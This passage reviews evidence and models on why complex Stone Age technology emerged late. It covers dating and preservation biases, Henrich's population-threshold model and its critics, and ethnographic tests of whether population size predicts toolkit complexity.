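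The Acheulean, the tradition of hand axes and cleavers, covers most of the middle period. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the earliest known Acheulean tools to about 1.76 million years ago and the start of the transition to the MSA to about 320,000–280,000 years ago. The Acheulean therefore lasted more than 1.4 million years, compared with about 4,000 years for the Still Bay on the usual dates.

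Paige warns against comparing industries in this way, because archaeologists have no common standard for how much variety one industry may contain. If they used the name "Still Bay" as loosely as they use "Acheulean", the Still Bay would be a much longer-lived industry. Hominins also added new practices during the Acheulean. Key lists regular bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, planned production of large flakes from prepared cores by about 900 ka, and fire use by 780 ka at the latest. He also lists barbed bone points by 800 ka, some 700,000 years before the disputed ones at Katanda. Even so, a rise of only two steps in 1.3 million years is very slow by later standards.

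To estimate when the pace picked up, Paige divided the record into slices of 100,000 years and counted how far the highest score rose in each. Paige then used a statistical model to estimate the date that best separated a slow period from a faster one. The 90 percent range for that date was 740 to 40 ka. It includes Richard Klein's proposed mutation at 50 ka, but also the 600 ka date and most of the known history of *Homo sapiens*. Because the model assumed a single change of pace, the analysis could not test whether the pace changed gradually or several times.

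The scores show no jump at the start of the Upper Paleolithic, but they could easily miss one. Paige had only 28 sequences for the 758,000 years before the Holocene, an average of one every 27,000 years, and they came from different continents. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that no existing dataset adequately tests whether technology tends to become more complex. One problem is that tools from Kenya, England and Finland do not belong to a single tradition that people improved over time.

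Counts of tool kinds in 1,195 assemblages are better evidence against a sudden change. The highest count, 17, comes from an assemblage at Twin Rivers in Zambia that dates to about 200 ka. None of the 225 Holocene assemblages in the sample has more than 16. The Twin Rivers count may be too high if the layer mixes tools from many generations, but the site makes it hard to argue that people began to use a wide range of stone tools only after 50 ka.

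Some of the longest sequences also have social explanations. Villagers in the Levant who made long blades by a difficult method around 11,600 years ago may have been craft specialists, and in Hawaii only a privileged class of experts made adzes. A person can spend years learning such a craft if others supply the food. But the longest sequence, from Finland, predates farming there by thousands of years, so long sequences did not require farming.

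### Why recent change looks faster

If the spear points in a region get 10 percent longer over one century and shrink back over the next, an archaeologist with layers 100 years apart will see rapid change, while one with layers 200 years apart will see none. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested whether measured rates of change generally depend on the time between layers in the archaeological record.

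Perreault collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artifacts, including arrowheads, cooking pots, houses and clay pipes. He expressed them in darwins, a unit that biologists use for changes in bodies:

rate = difference between the natural logarithms of the two sizes ÷ interval in millions of years

The rate of change was lower over longer intervals. On average, it varied with the interval raised to the power −0.6, so an interval ten times as long gave a rate a quarter as high. The typical change was 2.2 percent over one year (about 22,000 darwins) and 42 percent over 1,000 years (about 350 darwins). Points that grew by 2.2 percent every year for 1,000 years would end up billions of times their original length.

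Perreault gives two reasons why measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals. A longer interval is more likely to include reversals, which cancel out earlier changes. A useful object can also change only so much in size, however much time passes between measurements. Archaeologists usually have to measure older changes over longer intervals, so change looks faster in recent periods. Perreault thinks this effect could account for much of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record.

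If Perreault's formula holds for the Stone Age, a team comparing layers 1,000 years apart should measure a rate of change about 16 times higher than a team comparing layers 100,000 years apart, even if the underlying pace was the same. This is only a rough estimate, because most of the artifacts he studied are from the last few thousand years in North America. His rates also measure changes in size and don't measure how often people invented new kinds of tools.

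Uneven dating precision casts doubt on one of the main arguments for an Upper Paleolithic revolution. Mellars contrasted the slow change in Neanderthal technology with the quick turnover of Upper Paleolithic toolkits. Some of that contrast would appear even if both groups had changed their tools equally fast, because archaeologists can date the later layers more finely. Closely spaced Middle Stone Age layers, such as those at Sibudu, also show rapid change.

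Paige's highest scores are less open to this objection because a record high never falls, so ups and downs cannot cancel out. But a record high depends heavily on how many sites are available to researchers.

### The loss of old sites

Rivers, wind and frost destroy sites, and an old site has been exposed to them for longer. In 2009 the archaeologist Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated the rate of loss in *Correcting temporal frequency distributions for taphonomic bias*. They compared the number of dated volcanic deposits on land with the number of eruptions recorded in Greenland ice, which loses far fewer of its layers. Deposits on land became scarcer with age, roughly as follows:

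number surviving ∝ (t + 2176.4)^−1.39

Here t is the age in years. The formula predicts how many more deposits should survive from 20,000 years ago than from 40,000 years ago, if equal numbers formed at both times:

(42,176.4 ÷ 22,176.4)^1.39 = 1.902^1.39 ≈ 2.4

An archaeologist who finds 24 sites from 20 ka and ten from 40 ka therefore has no evidence that the population grew.

Using the formula for the MSA is risky because Surovell's team fitted it to roughly the past 40,000 years. It implies that about 11 times as many sites should survive from 50 ka as from 300 ka, but it assumes that a deposit becomes safer as it ages. If the risk of destruction stayed constant, at a level that matched the formula's ratio of 2.4 between 20 and 40 ka, the ratio between 50 and 300 ka would be about 70,000. Caves may follow neither pattern, since they shelter their deposits from much of the weather.

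The shortage of old sites affects the estimated date of the speed-up. Paige had 12 sequences from before 770 ka and 44 from the much shorter period since, so the later period is about 12 times as densely sampled. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. Paige therefore reran the analysis on thousands of simulated datasets, each with only about three of the later sequences, and allowed for errors in dates and scores. The 90 percent range for the speed-up widened to between 3.39 million years ago and the present, which is practically the whole record, though dates in the past million years were still the most likely.

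Missing sites can also make gradual change look sudden. If a toolkit changed a little every thousand years but only its first and last stages survive, it will seem to have changed in one leap. *Game-Changing Innovations* makes this point, but its mathematical model also produces real leaps through culture alone. The paper therefore cautions against treating a leap in the record as evidence of biological change, even when the leap is real.

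Sparse records can also hide the loss of a skill. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the simple flake industry that preceded the Acheulean. They found none large enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. But they judged each gap against the others, so a loss that lasted no longer than the usual gap between sites would not stand out.

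### Belongings that would not survive

Decay removes only some kinds of object, whereas the loss of a site removes everything. Stibbard-Hawkes used the belongings of the Hadza, the Mbuti and the G//ana to estimate what an archaeologist would find of each group. Most of their sets of belongings are small, perhaps because people who move camp often have to carry what they own. Once he excluded traded materials, few objects had parts with a moderate or strong chance of leaving a trace.

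The surviving objects would also be a misleading sample. Tools for preparing food and working materials are more likely than other objects to have durable parts, so an excavator would learn a good deal about how these people processed food and very little about their symbols. The three groups differ substantially in the materials they use, so one would leave more evidence than another for reasons unrelated to ability.

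Decay creates a false speed-up in the record when people switch to more durable materials. If people in every period made 90 percent of their belongings from wood, hide and fiber, there would be no such effect, because archaeologists would underestimate every period to the same extent. Hunters on the open plains of ice-age Europe had mammoth ivory and reindeer antler to carve and fewer trees than people in the tropics. A figure carved in ivory might last 40,000 years, while an equally good one in wood would usually rot within decades or centuries.

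A few waterlogged sites show how much is missing from the record. Paige notes that the oldest known wooden spears come from such sites in northern Europe, and wrote in 2022 that similar Pleistocene deposits probably do not exist at lower latitudes. A year later, archaeologists reported the 476,000-year-old joined timbers from Zambia. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures may have begun accumulating improvements before 600 ka without leaving any trace.

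### Where archaeologists have dug

Europe had a long head start in prehistoric archaeology, and the South African coast now has some of the most closely studied MSA sites, including Blombos and Pinnacle Point. In central Africa, by contrast, the case for early barbed points rests on one disputed locality. Key describes West Africa's Oldowan sites as largely undocumented, although they probably exist.

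Databases can add to the imbalance. The 2023 dataset of procedural units has no entries from South America, Asia or West Africa. Paige and Perreault attribute this partly to language barriers and partly to their need for detailed descriptions, which are less common in some research traditions. They also did not record the size of each collection, although rare techniques are more likely to turn up in large ones.

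Uneven digging matters most for claims about where something happened first. Suppose people practiced a craft for a known length of time, and researchers have dated a few sites scattered at random across that period. On average, the oldest site will be younger than the true beginning by

length of the period ÷ (number of dated sites + 1)

If a craft lasted from 150 to 50 ka, the oldest of 19 dated sites in a region would on average be 5,000 years younger than the craft's start, compared with 50,000 years in a region with only one dated site. The craft would usually seem to have begun in the well-studied region, even if people in both regions took it up in the same year.

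Key reports estimates that use the spacing in time of known sites to correct for this delay. They move the start of the Acheulean back only slightly, from 1.76 to 1.82 million years ago. The correction for flaked stone tools in general is much larger, from 3.3 to about 3.9 million years ago, because the earliest site is so much older than the rest. Key thinks the underlying dates don't justify such precise figures.

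### Findings that withstand the biases

The long-term rise in complexity is reasonably secure. Sampling more sites can raise the highest complexity score, but it has no consistent effect on the median, which doubled from 5 before 800,000 years ago to 10 afterward. Decay is a minor problem for stone. Researchers may have favored more elaborate toolkits for detailed description, but they had the same reason to do so for early sites as for late ones.

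The date of the acceleration is much less certain. The 600 ka estimate depends on the choice of baseline, and correcting for the number of sites leaves a range of dates too wide to favor any particular cause. These counts therefore neither support nor rule out a change in the brain at 50 ka.

The evidence for an increase in ornaments during the European Upper Paleolithic is stronger, because Bar-Yosef compared the share of assemblages that contain them. Site loss destroys beads and stone tools together, so it reduces the number of assemblages with beads without changing their share. Decay could change the share, but bone often survives well at Neanderthal sites. The evidence still covers only Europe and its neighbors, and a change in the materials used for ornaments could explain part of the increase.

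The biases are worst for Africa between 300 and 100 ka, a period that covers most of the delay. Few sites survive, large regions have hardly any, and the dates are imprecise. The 95 percent range for the age of the fossil layer at Jebel Irhoud spans 136,000 years, long enough to contain more than 30 industries as brief as the Still Bay. If people then developed an elaborate toolkit and gave it up 4,000 years later, archaeologists would be lucky to find it, and they would need better dates to tell how briefly it lasted.

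## Mathematical models of population and culture

Stone tools show that technology grew more complex, but not why it took so long. Early people may have been capable of more complex technology but lived in populations too small or scattered to build up the skills for it. Researchers use mathematical models to test whether this could explain the delay. They give everyone in the model the same ability to learn, vary the population size or the contact between people, and calculate how skills change over many generations.

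### Henrich's threshold

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, devised the most influential of these models to explain why people in Tasmania had lost complex tools. It starts with N people who vary in their skill at a task such as making arrows. Every learner copies the most skilled person, but imperfectly:

- a typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn;
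- copies vary with a spread β, because learners make different mistakes and try different things.

Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. A few learners therefore end up better than the person they copied, either by luck or by experimenting.

The change in average skill over one generation is the difference between two amounts. The best of N people is expected to be β × ln N better than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy is worse than the original by α − 0.577β. (The number 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve, whose average lies 0.577β above its most common value.) If everyone copies the best person, then

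change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if this is above zero, which requires

N > exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α is six times β, the threshold is about 227 people, and only one learner in 400 surpasses the person copied. A population of 227 produces such a learner in about 43 percent of generations, and the gains in those generations just make up for the losses in the rest. The threshold rises to about 616 if α is seven times β, and each further increase of one in α/β multiplies it by about 2.7.

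The table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of β, for two sizes of population.

| α/β | Threshold | Change with 1,000 people | Change with 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| 7 | 616 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| 9 | 4,551 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

If a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving more slowly at the two easier skills but start to lose the skill with a ratio of 8. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first and may keep improving at simple ones.

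N is the number of people who could learn a given skill from one another, which may be far smaller than the total population. For a population of 4,000, Henrich estimated N at 800 to 1,000, after excluding children, one sex and, for the lower figure, older adults. N can also be larger than any single group if people often meet members of neighboring groups.

The model could explain why some inventions appear and then vanish. In a population below the threshold, gifted people may repeatedly reinvent a technique, but their pupils lose it before it becomes common enough for archaeologists to find.

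Many children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich calculated that this slows change but does not change the threshold. This result assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy a parent. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying an expert, and half of all learners copy a parent, the threshold roughly doubles because only the other half are trying to match the best person.

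The archaeologist Stephen Shennan had found a similar effect of population size in 2001. *Influence of changing environment on Shennan-type evolution of stone-age cultural innovation* (Lima and Stauffer, 2010) describes his simulation, in which each person has a set of cultural traits and does better the closer each trait is to an ideal value. Larger populations came closer to the ideal. Lima and Stauffer then let the ideal values shift at random, as they might in a changing climate. People with 100 traits coped only if the ideals shifted in no more than about one generation in 100, while people with ten traits coped even with a shift in every generation. Part of this difference arises because the formula adds up the mismatches across traits, which penalizes people who have more traits.

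### Many groups linked by migration

Shennan later worked with Mark Thomas and Adam Powell on *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), which extends Henrich's model to many small groups. Each learner first copies a parent and may then copy a more skilled adult. Learners are more likely to choose adults with a larger lead in skill. Some people move to other groups. The team simulated 100 groups for 100 generations and averaged the results of 100 runs.

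Skill grew more where groups lived closer together. When one half of the simulated region had ten times the density of the other, it stayed more skilled even though people could move between the two. Longer migration distances had the same effect as higher density. But once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Contact therefore mattered more than total numbers, because newcomers gave learners a wider choice of teachers.

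Powell's team then tried to work out when real populations became dense enough, using past population sizes estimated from mitochondrial DNA. The estimated effective population of Europe at 45 ka was 2,905. Dividing this by Europe's habitable area gave about one person per 3,000 square kilometers. The team took that as the critical density and used the estimates to find when other regions had reached it.

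| Region | Date the region reached the critical density | Date of the evidence the team cited |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45 ka | 45 ka |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101 ka | about 90–70 ka |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40 ka | about 45 ka |
| Southern Asia | 52 ka | about 30 ka |
| Northern and central Asia | 40 ka | about 22 ka |

The model necessarily matches Europe, because the team used the European date to set the threshold. Only the other four regions test the idea, and the model's dates for two of them are off by about 20,000 years. The team suggests that the genetic method may have overestimated early populations in Asia by assuming that people in a region mate at random, or that groups in southern Asia may have had too little contact.

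The African result looked impressive in 2009, and it still fits the engraved ochre at Blombos, which begins at about the same date. But later finds no longer fit the result for North Africa. The beads from Bizmoune in Morocco are about 100,000 years older than the date at which the region supposedly became densely populated enough.

The genetic estimates also show no fall in Africa's population between 70 and 40 ka, when, according to Powell's team, the early innovations were missing. The team replies that a method based on a single stretch of DNA could miss a population crash followed by a recovery. That is true, but the same limitation weakens the dates that the team relied on.

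### How many people were there?

The estimate for Europe is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 280 to 15,934. The critical density could therefore be a tenth of the published figure or more than five times as high, and either would change the date for every other region.

A more basic problem is that the 2009 estimate relies on the DNA of living people, while ancient genomes have since shown that most of the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe left few or no descendants there. Much of the evidence that living Europeans' DNA provides for 45 ka therefore concerns ancestors who lived elsewhere. The group that lived at Ranis, Germany, at that time had an effective population size of only about 300.

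In Africa the problem is the opposite. At the critical density, all of sub-Saharan Africa would have had an effective population of about 7,900. Ancient genomes from South Africa imply that southern Africans alone had an effective population of about 30,000 around 200 ka. The two figures come from different kinds of DNA, so the comparison is rough. But if the true number was even half the newer estimate, southern Africans passed the critical density about 100,000 years earlier than Powell's team thought, and population density cannot explain why they took so long to engrave ochre or string beads.

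Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) note in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* that there is no clear archaeological sign that Africa's population grew between 50 and 45 ka.

None of these methods measures the number of skilled people a learner could watch, which is the input the models require. An effective population of 10,000 could be a network of groups that met every year or hundreds of groups that hardly ever met.

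### Objections to the assumptions

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested the assumptions that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes exceptionally skilled people fairly common, and that learners are good at choosing skilled teachers.

Henrich's result also holds when skill follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, but population size has a weaker effect. With the same spread of skill, raising the population from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the best person's lead over the average by about a third as much as it does with a Gumbel distribution.

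The result from Powell's team depended on how learners chose their teachers. When learners chose their second teacher at random, population size made almost no difference, except in very small populations. When they preferred teachers with typical skills, it made no difference. Even when learners favored skilled teachers, a population of 250 could sustain nearly the same level of skill as one of 1,000.

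Vaesen judged the two models differently because Henrich wanted to explain a loss of skills, while Powell's team wanted to explain a gain. If people lose skills even when everyone copies the best person, they should lose them at least as easily when they copy someone less skilled. But assuming that people copy the best person made a gain easier for Powell's team to explain.

By 2016 Vaesen had turned against both models. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue that if people copy whatever is most common, population size has no effect on skill, so a fall in population cannot cause a loss of skill. They also point out that people can practice more to make up for having fewer good teachers. And a community whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 need not give up nets, because it may have fewer people to feed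 or can trade for other food.

The effect of population size therefore depends largely on how people in small societies learn. According to Henrich, some studies attribute 70 to 80 percent of craft learning to parents, while others find that parents explain only about 5 percent of the variation in adult behavior. Vaesen and colleagues favor the higher figures, but they also cite Siberian hunter-gatherers who learn first from a parent and later refine their skills in several ways, including copying successful people. A model in which learners choose a teacher at random is probably as unrealistic as one in which they always find the best teacher. The real effect of population size likely lies between what these models predict, and it may differ from one skill to another.

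Another objection concerns the meaning of "complex". In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defines complexity by how much the parts of a technology depend on one another. A heavier arrowhead, for instance, may fly badly unless the maker also changes the shaft and the bow. In the paper's simulation, a technology is a string of zeros and ones, and how much each digit adds to the technology's performance depends on a set number of the other digits.

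Larger populations did better with simple technologies but lost their advantage with very intricate ones. In one case the technology had 50 parts, each affected by 30 or more others, and learners had a 1 percent chance of miscopying each part. On some measures, 10,000 people then did no better than ten. Two things went wrong:

1. With 50 parts, a learner had a 39.5 percent chance of making at least one mistake, and a single mistake could ruin the whole design.
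2. The best designs were only slightly better than the rest, so learners often copied worse ones.

When the team let every learner identify the best person without fail, larger populations kept their advantage in most cases.

Few stone tools are likely to be that intricate. The longest toolmaking sequence in Paige's data has 19 steps, so if people copied accurately, most stone technologies should fall in the range where larger populations help. The objection is stronger for technologies such as boats or poisoned arrows, where one wrong detail can make the whole object useless.

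Madsen and Lipo suspect that, in real life, population size matters less than how people teach. Their 2014 paper, *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, presents a model in which people can learn a technique only if they already know the ones it builds on. The simulated people built up richer sets of skills when others often taught them the missing steps. Better teaching could spread as a custom, so this explanation would also allow a delay without any change in the brain.

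### Combining ideas from different groups

Models by Henrich and by Powell's team describe how people keep and improve a skill, but not where new tools come from. Creanza and colleagues include three kinds of invention: rare breakthroughs, which they call "lucky leaps"; a few related tools that each breakthrough brings; and tools that can be made by combining any two breakthroughs. In their model, a larger population is more likely to invent a tool and less likely to lose it.

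These rules make culture extremely sensitive to population size. If the population doubles, people make breakthroughs twice as often and each one lasts twice as long, so the population has four times as many at any given time. The number of possible pairs of breakthroughs then rises about 16-fold. In one simulation, a population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, while the same number of people split into two isolated halves had about 8,000.

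The simulated effects of contact depended on how often it happened:

- After a rare visit, the newcomer's ideas combined with local ones in a burst of invention, but the total then sank back to its old level.
- With frequent visits, the total stayed high.
- If some new combinations increased the food supply, the population grew, which led to more contact and more inventions.

The burst and decline after a rare visit resembles the short-lived innovations of the African Middle Stone Age. Contact could also explain a surge in innovation without population growth, and there is little evidence of such growth in Africa. Materials often traveled more than 100 kilometers in the Upper Paleolithic but only occasionally earlier. However, Creanza and colleagues say they cannot tell whether contact led to the inventions or the inventions made travel easier.

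The size of these effects depends on generous assumptions. In the simulations, every pair of breakthroughs produces a useful tool, and in most of them a single migrant brings everything that the home population knows. The team also assumed that larger populations lose fewer tools, so the model is not evidence that they do. The model fits Neanderthals poorly. Their effective population was about a third of ours, according to estimates cited by Creanza and colleagues, so under the model's rules they should have had about one ninth as many breakthroughs and one eightieth as many combinations. Yet Paige's scores for stone tools are about the same for Neanderthals and for *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene. The team did not try to fit the model to real data, and this comparison suggests that it would have fit poorly.

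More contact is not always better, because people who all learn from one another may settle on the same solution. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) model technology as a branching tree in which each invention opens two further paths. An isolated person who invents A can go on to AA or AB, but not to BA. Learners sometimes miscopy a technique and end up with a simpler version, and this is more likely with more complex techniques.

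Derex and colleagues modeled a population of fixed size divided into different numbers of groups. A single large group kept its complex techniques but explored few lines of technical development. Dividing the population into many tiny groups led to wider exploration, but the groups lost the techniques they found. Culture accumulated fastest at an intermediate level of division, where separate groups developed different techniques and occasional visitors made it possible to combine them. Medieval shipbuilders borrowed in a similar way when they hung rudders on a type of hinge developed for castle and cathedral doors.

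*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* offers some support for this argument. It reports that the variety of opening moves after the Second World War was greatest when players belonged to many small communities, and fell as they joined fewer, larger ones. But the finding supports only half of the argument, because it does not show that the divided players built up better strategies.

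Small groups also risk dying out. In the simulations in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, frequent extinction of local groups reduced cultural variety and slowed cumulative change, even though individuals were just as able to innovate. Middle Paleolithic tools might have changed slowly because groups often died out. The simulated traits were neutral, neither helping nor harming anyone, so the result applies more directly to decorative styles than to useful weapons.

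Together these models make the population account harder to test. Powell's team expects more contact to help innovation, while Derex and colleagues expect it to help up to a point and then do harm. Without a way to measure contact in the Middle Stone Age, researchers could attribute a burst of innovation to rising contact and its end to either too little contact or too much.

### Late takeoff without a trigger

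If more people produce more inventions, and inventions produce more food, population and technology should drive each other upward. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, by Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, finds that this pattern roughly fits the Holocene but calls the late Pleistocene a great puzzle. Anyone who attributes the delay to small populations also has to explain why they stayed small for so long.

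One possible answer is that growth rarely gets started at all. In Winters and Charbonneau's *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (2025), one string of digits stands for a society's technology and another for its needs, problems and goals. The better the two strings match, the more resources the society gets:

resources = complexity of needs × match − complexity of technology × (1 − match)

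If both strings have ten digits and the match is 80 percent, the society gets 8 − 2 = 6 units. It uses these to try changes to either string, which can lengthen it, shorten it or alter it without changing its length. If the match falls below half, a society with strings of equal length loses units, and the simulation ends when its reserves run out.

About 98 percent of the simulated societies ran out of resources. Some of the rest stayed simple for a long time and then took off. Growth accelerated because each gain supplied resources for further attempts. This growth required strong selection for changes that improved fit, along with enough random change to keep the society from settling into a simple routine.

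In this model, societies with the same starting complexity and the same rules can take off at very different times or never, so a late takeoff need not have a special cause. But the 98 percent figure is not an estimate for real societies, because it covers a wide range of settings, including some in which societies adopt nearly every change whether or not it helps. Each society in the model also has no neighbors to learn from.

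All these models show that a long delay is possible without any change in people's minds, which undermines the argument that a late rise in complex technology must reflect a late change in the brain. They do not show that population caused the delay, because the same equations allow for other causes. In Henrich's model, lowering α/β from 7 to 6 reduces the threshold from 616 people to 227, so a population of 300 would begin to gain skill instead of losing it. A slightly better memory, more patient teaching or an easier technique could lower α/β in this way.

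Henrich's account predicts that the number of people in contact rises before technology speeds up, a prediction that could distinguish it from the alternatives. To test this in the Middle Stone Age, archaeologists would have to date both changes closely enough to tell which came first, but they still disagree by tens of thousands of years about the age of the toolkits at Diepkloof.

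## Does population size predict real toolkits?

Archaeologists cannot count the people of the Middle Stone Age, but ethnographers and travelers recorded the population sizes and belongings of many later societies. Anthropologists have used those records to test the prediction of Henrich's model that larger populations have more tools and more complex ones. They found this pattern among Pacific islanders and among farmers and herders, but not among hunter-gatherers, whose way of life was closest to that of Pleistocene people.

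### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the islanders' culture then slowly declined until Europeans arrived. According to Henrich's 2004 paper, they probably lost boomerangs and spear-throwers, barbed spears and spears for fishing, nets, warm clothes, and tools that were made of bone or had handles. Henrich argued that isolation caused these losses by leaving learners with fewer experts to copy.

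Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artifacts that Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Excavators have found the points at several early sites, Europeans saw none in use, and production probably ended about 4,000 years ago. The evidence for the other losses is weaker. Mainlanders had spear-throwers and boomerangs when Europeans arrived, but wood rots, so nobody can show that Tasmanians ever had them.

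Bone points were also easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians who had stopped making them still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre. This counts against Henrich's account, because his model predicts that a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first.

The timing is also a problem for the model. The points disappeared at least 6,000 years, or about 200 generations, after the sea rose. The model can produce a loss this slow only if the population was just below the threshold or started with a great deal of skill.

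Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it, but added that critics should consider the whole set of skills that a tool belongs to. If people used the points to sew fitted clothes, for example, they may have lost much more than the points. That is possible, but Tasmania is now a weak example of the effect that archaeologists named after it.

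### Ten Pacific societies

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the marine foraging tools of ten societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Because water separates islanders from their neighbors, an island's population is a better guide to how many people could learn from one another than a population count on a continent. For each society, Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool, calculated the average number of parts per tool, and rated contact with other islands as high or low. *Poisson Regression*, an online statistics lesson, reproduces their data.

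| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
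| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

On these figures, a population ten times as large has slightly less than twice as many kinds of tool. The logarithm of population accounts for about 65 percent of the variation in the number of kinds and 53 percent of the variation in parts per tool. Hawaii strongly influences these results because it had almost 16 times as many people as Tonga, the next largest population. Without Hawaii, the shares fall to 52 and 34 percent, and the link between population and parts per tool is no longer statistically significant.

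Contact seems to matter as well. Yap, with high contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while Manus, with low contact, had only 28 despite having nearly three times as many people. Four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than their population would predict, and four of the five low-contact ones had fewer. But a split that favorable would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the high-contact Trobriand Islanders had the second-smallest toolkit of all.

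Kline and Boyd concluded that populations with similar mental abilities could leave very different archaeological records. Their data support this, at least for the number of tools. All ten societies they studied fished in the tropics, so climate is less likely to explain the differences in their toolkits than it would be in a worldwide sample.

### Hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders

The main rival theory is that people make elaborate tools when coming home without food would put them in danger. Inuit hunters, for instance, tied floats to their harpoons to make it harder for a seal to dive. On this view, toolkits should be richest where food is least reliable, however many people live there.

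Most tests of the two theories count tools using a method that the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt devised. It includes only tools that people use directly to get food, and measures each tool's complexity by its number of physically distinct parts. A plain digging stick has one part, while an arrow with a shaft, a point, a binding and feathers has four. The focus on food is reasonable because tools for getting and processing food dominate the archaeological record until the Holocene, as *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* points out.

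Mark Collard's team applied the method to 20 hunter-gatherer groups from several continents. Population had no significant effect on the number of tools or parts. Only two measures of the risk of food shortage did, the yearly growth of plants and a figure called effective temperature:

effective temperature = (18W − 10C) ÷ (W − C + 8)

W and C are the average temperatures of the warmest and coldest months, in degrees Celsius. A tropical coast with averages of 27 and 25 degrees scores 23.6, and an Arctic coast with averages of 10 and −25 scores 10. A low score means a short growing season and a higher risk of going hungry. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that a later study of North American groups from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries also supported the risk explanation.

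Farmers and herders gave the opposite result. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 groups from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Their counts included tools for irrigating fields, scaring off birds, and processing and storing food. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Adding rainfall and effective temperature as measures of risk raised those figures only to 30 and 41 percent, and neither measure was statistically significant.

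Collard and colleagues offer several ways to reconcile the results. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing know-how, which would make up for small numbers. Or population may matter only above a certain size, since many of the farming groups were much larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group, which had about 12,000 people. The Pacific data cast some doubt on the last explanation. Among the seven island societies with fewer than 12,000 people, the larger ones still tended to have more tools, though seven are too few to be sure.

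Large societies also have specialists. A full-time blacksmith or carpenter gets far more practice than a farmer who makes a tool now and then, so a large population may have complex tools because it divides up the work. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the studies that supported a link with population allowed for this. Henrich and colleagues answer that specialization is itself a response to growing knowledge, because no one can learn everything. If so, specialization is one way that larger populations produce better tools. But it would not help explain Pleistocene toolkits, because communities then were probably too small to support many full-time craftspeople.

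### The 2016 exchange

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only the Pacific study and the one on farmers and herders supported population size. Of the other six, four found that only the risk of food shortage mattered, and one found that mobility mattered too, as expected if people who often move camp limit what they carry. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a similar tally by Collard's team, in which more than two-thirds of the tests went against the population hypothesis.

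Henrich and colleagues object that such tallies count much of the evidence more than once. Several of the six studies used the same or very similar data, and they say one contained no test. They also argue that the studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, and the hunter-gatherers in the samples shared a great deal of it with their neighbors.

In western North America, for example, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money, which came from as far away as British Columbia. Baskets, bows and obsidian also spread widely. Yet one study treated these groups as separate populations, and did the same with nine groups of Shoshone and four of Paiute. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tools in each American city and expecting bigger cities to have more.

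The population figures are doubtful. Most of the studies took them from a compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of his figures with those of Martin Baumhoff, who had kept only groups with reliable counts. Only one matched. Binford gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts and Baumhoff gives 3,900. For the Mono Lake Paiute the figures are 170 and 7,032, and a third source gives 3,640. Errors that large would hide a real link between population and tools in a sample of 20 groups.

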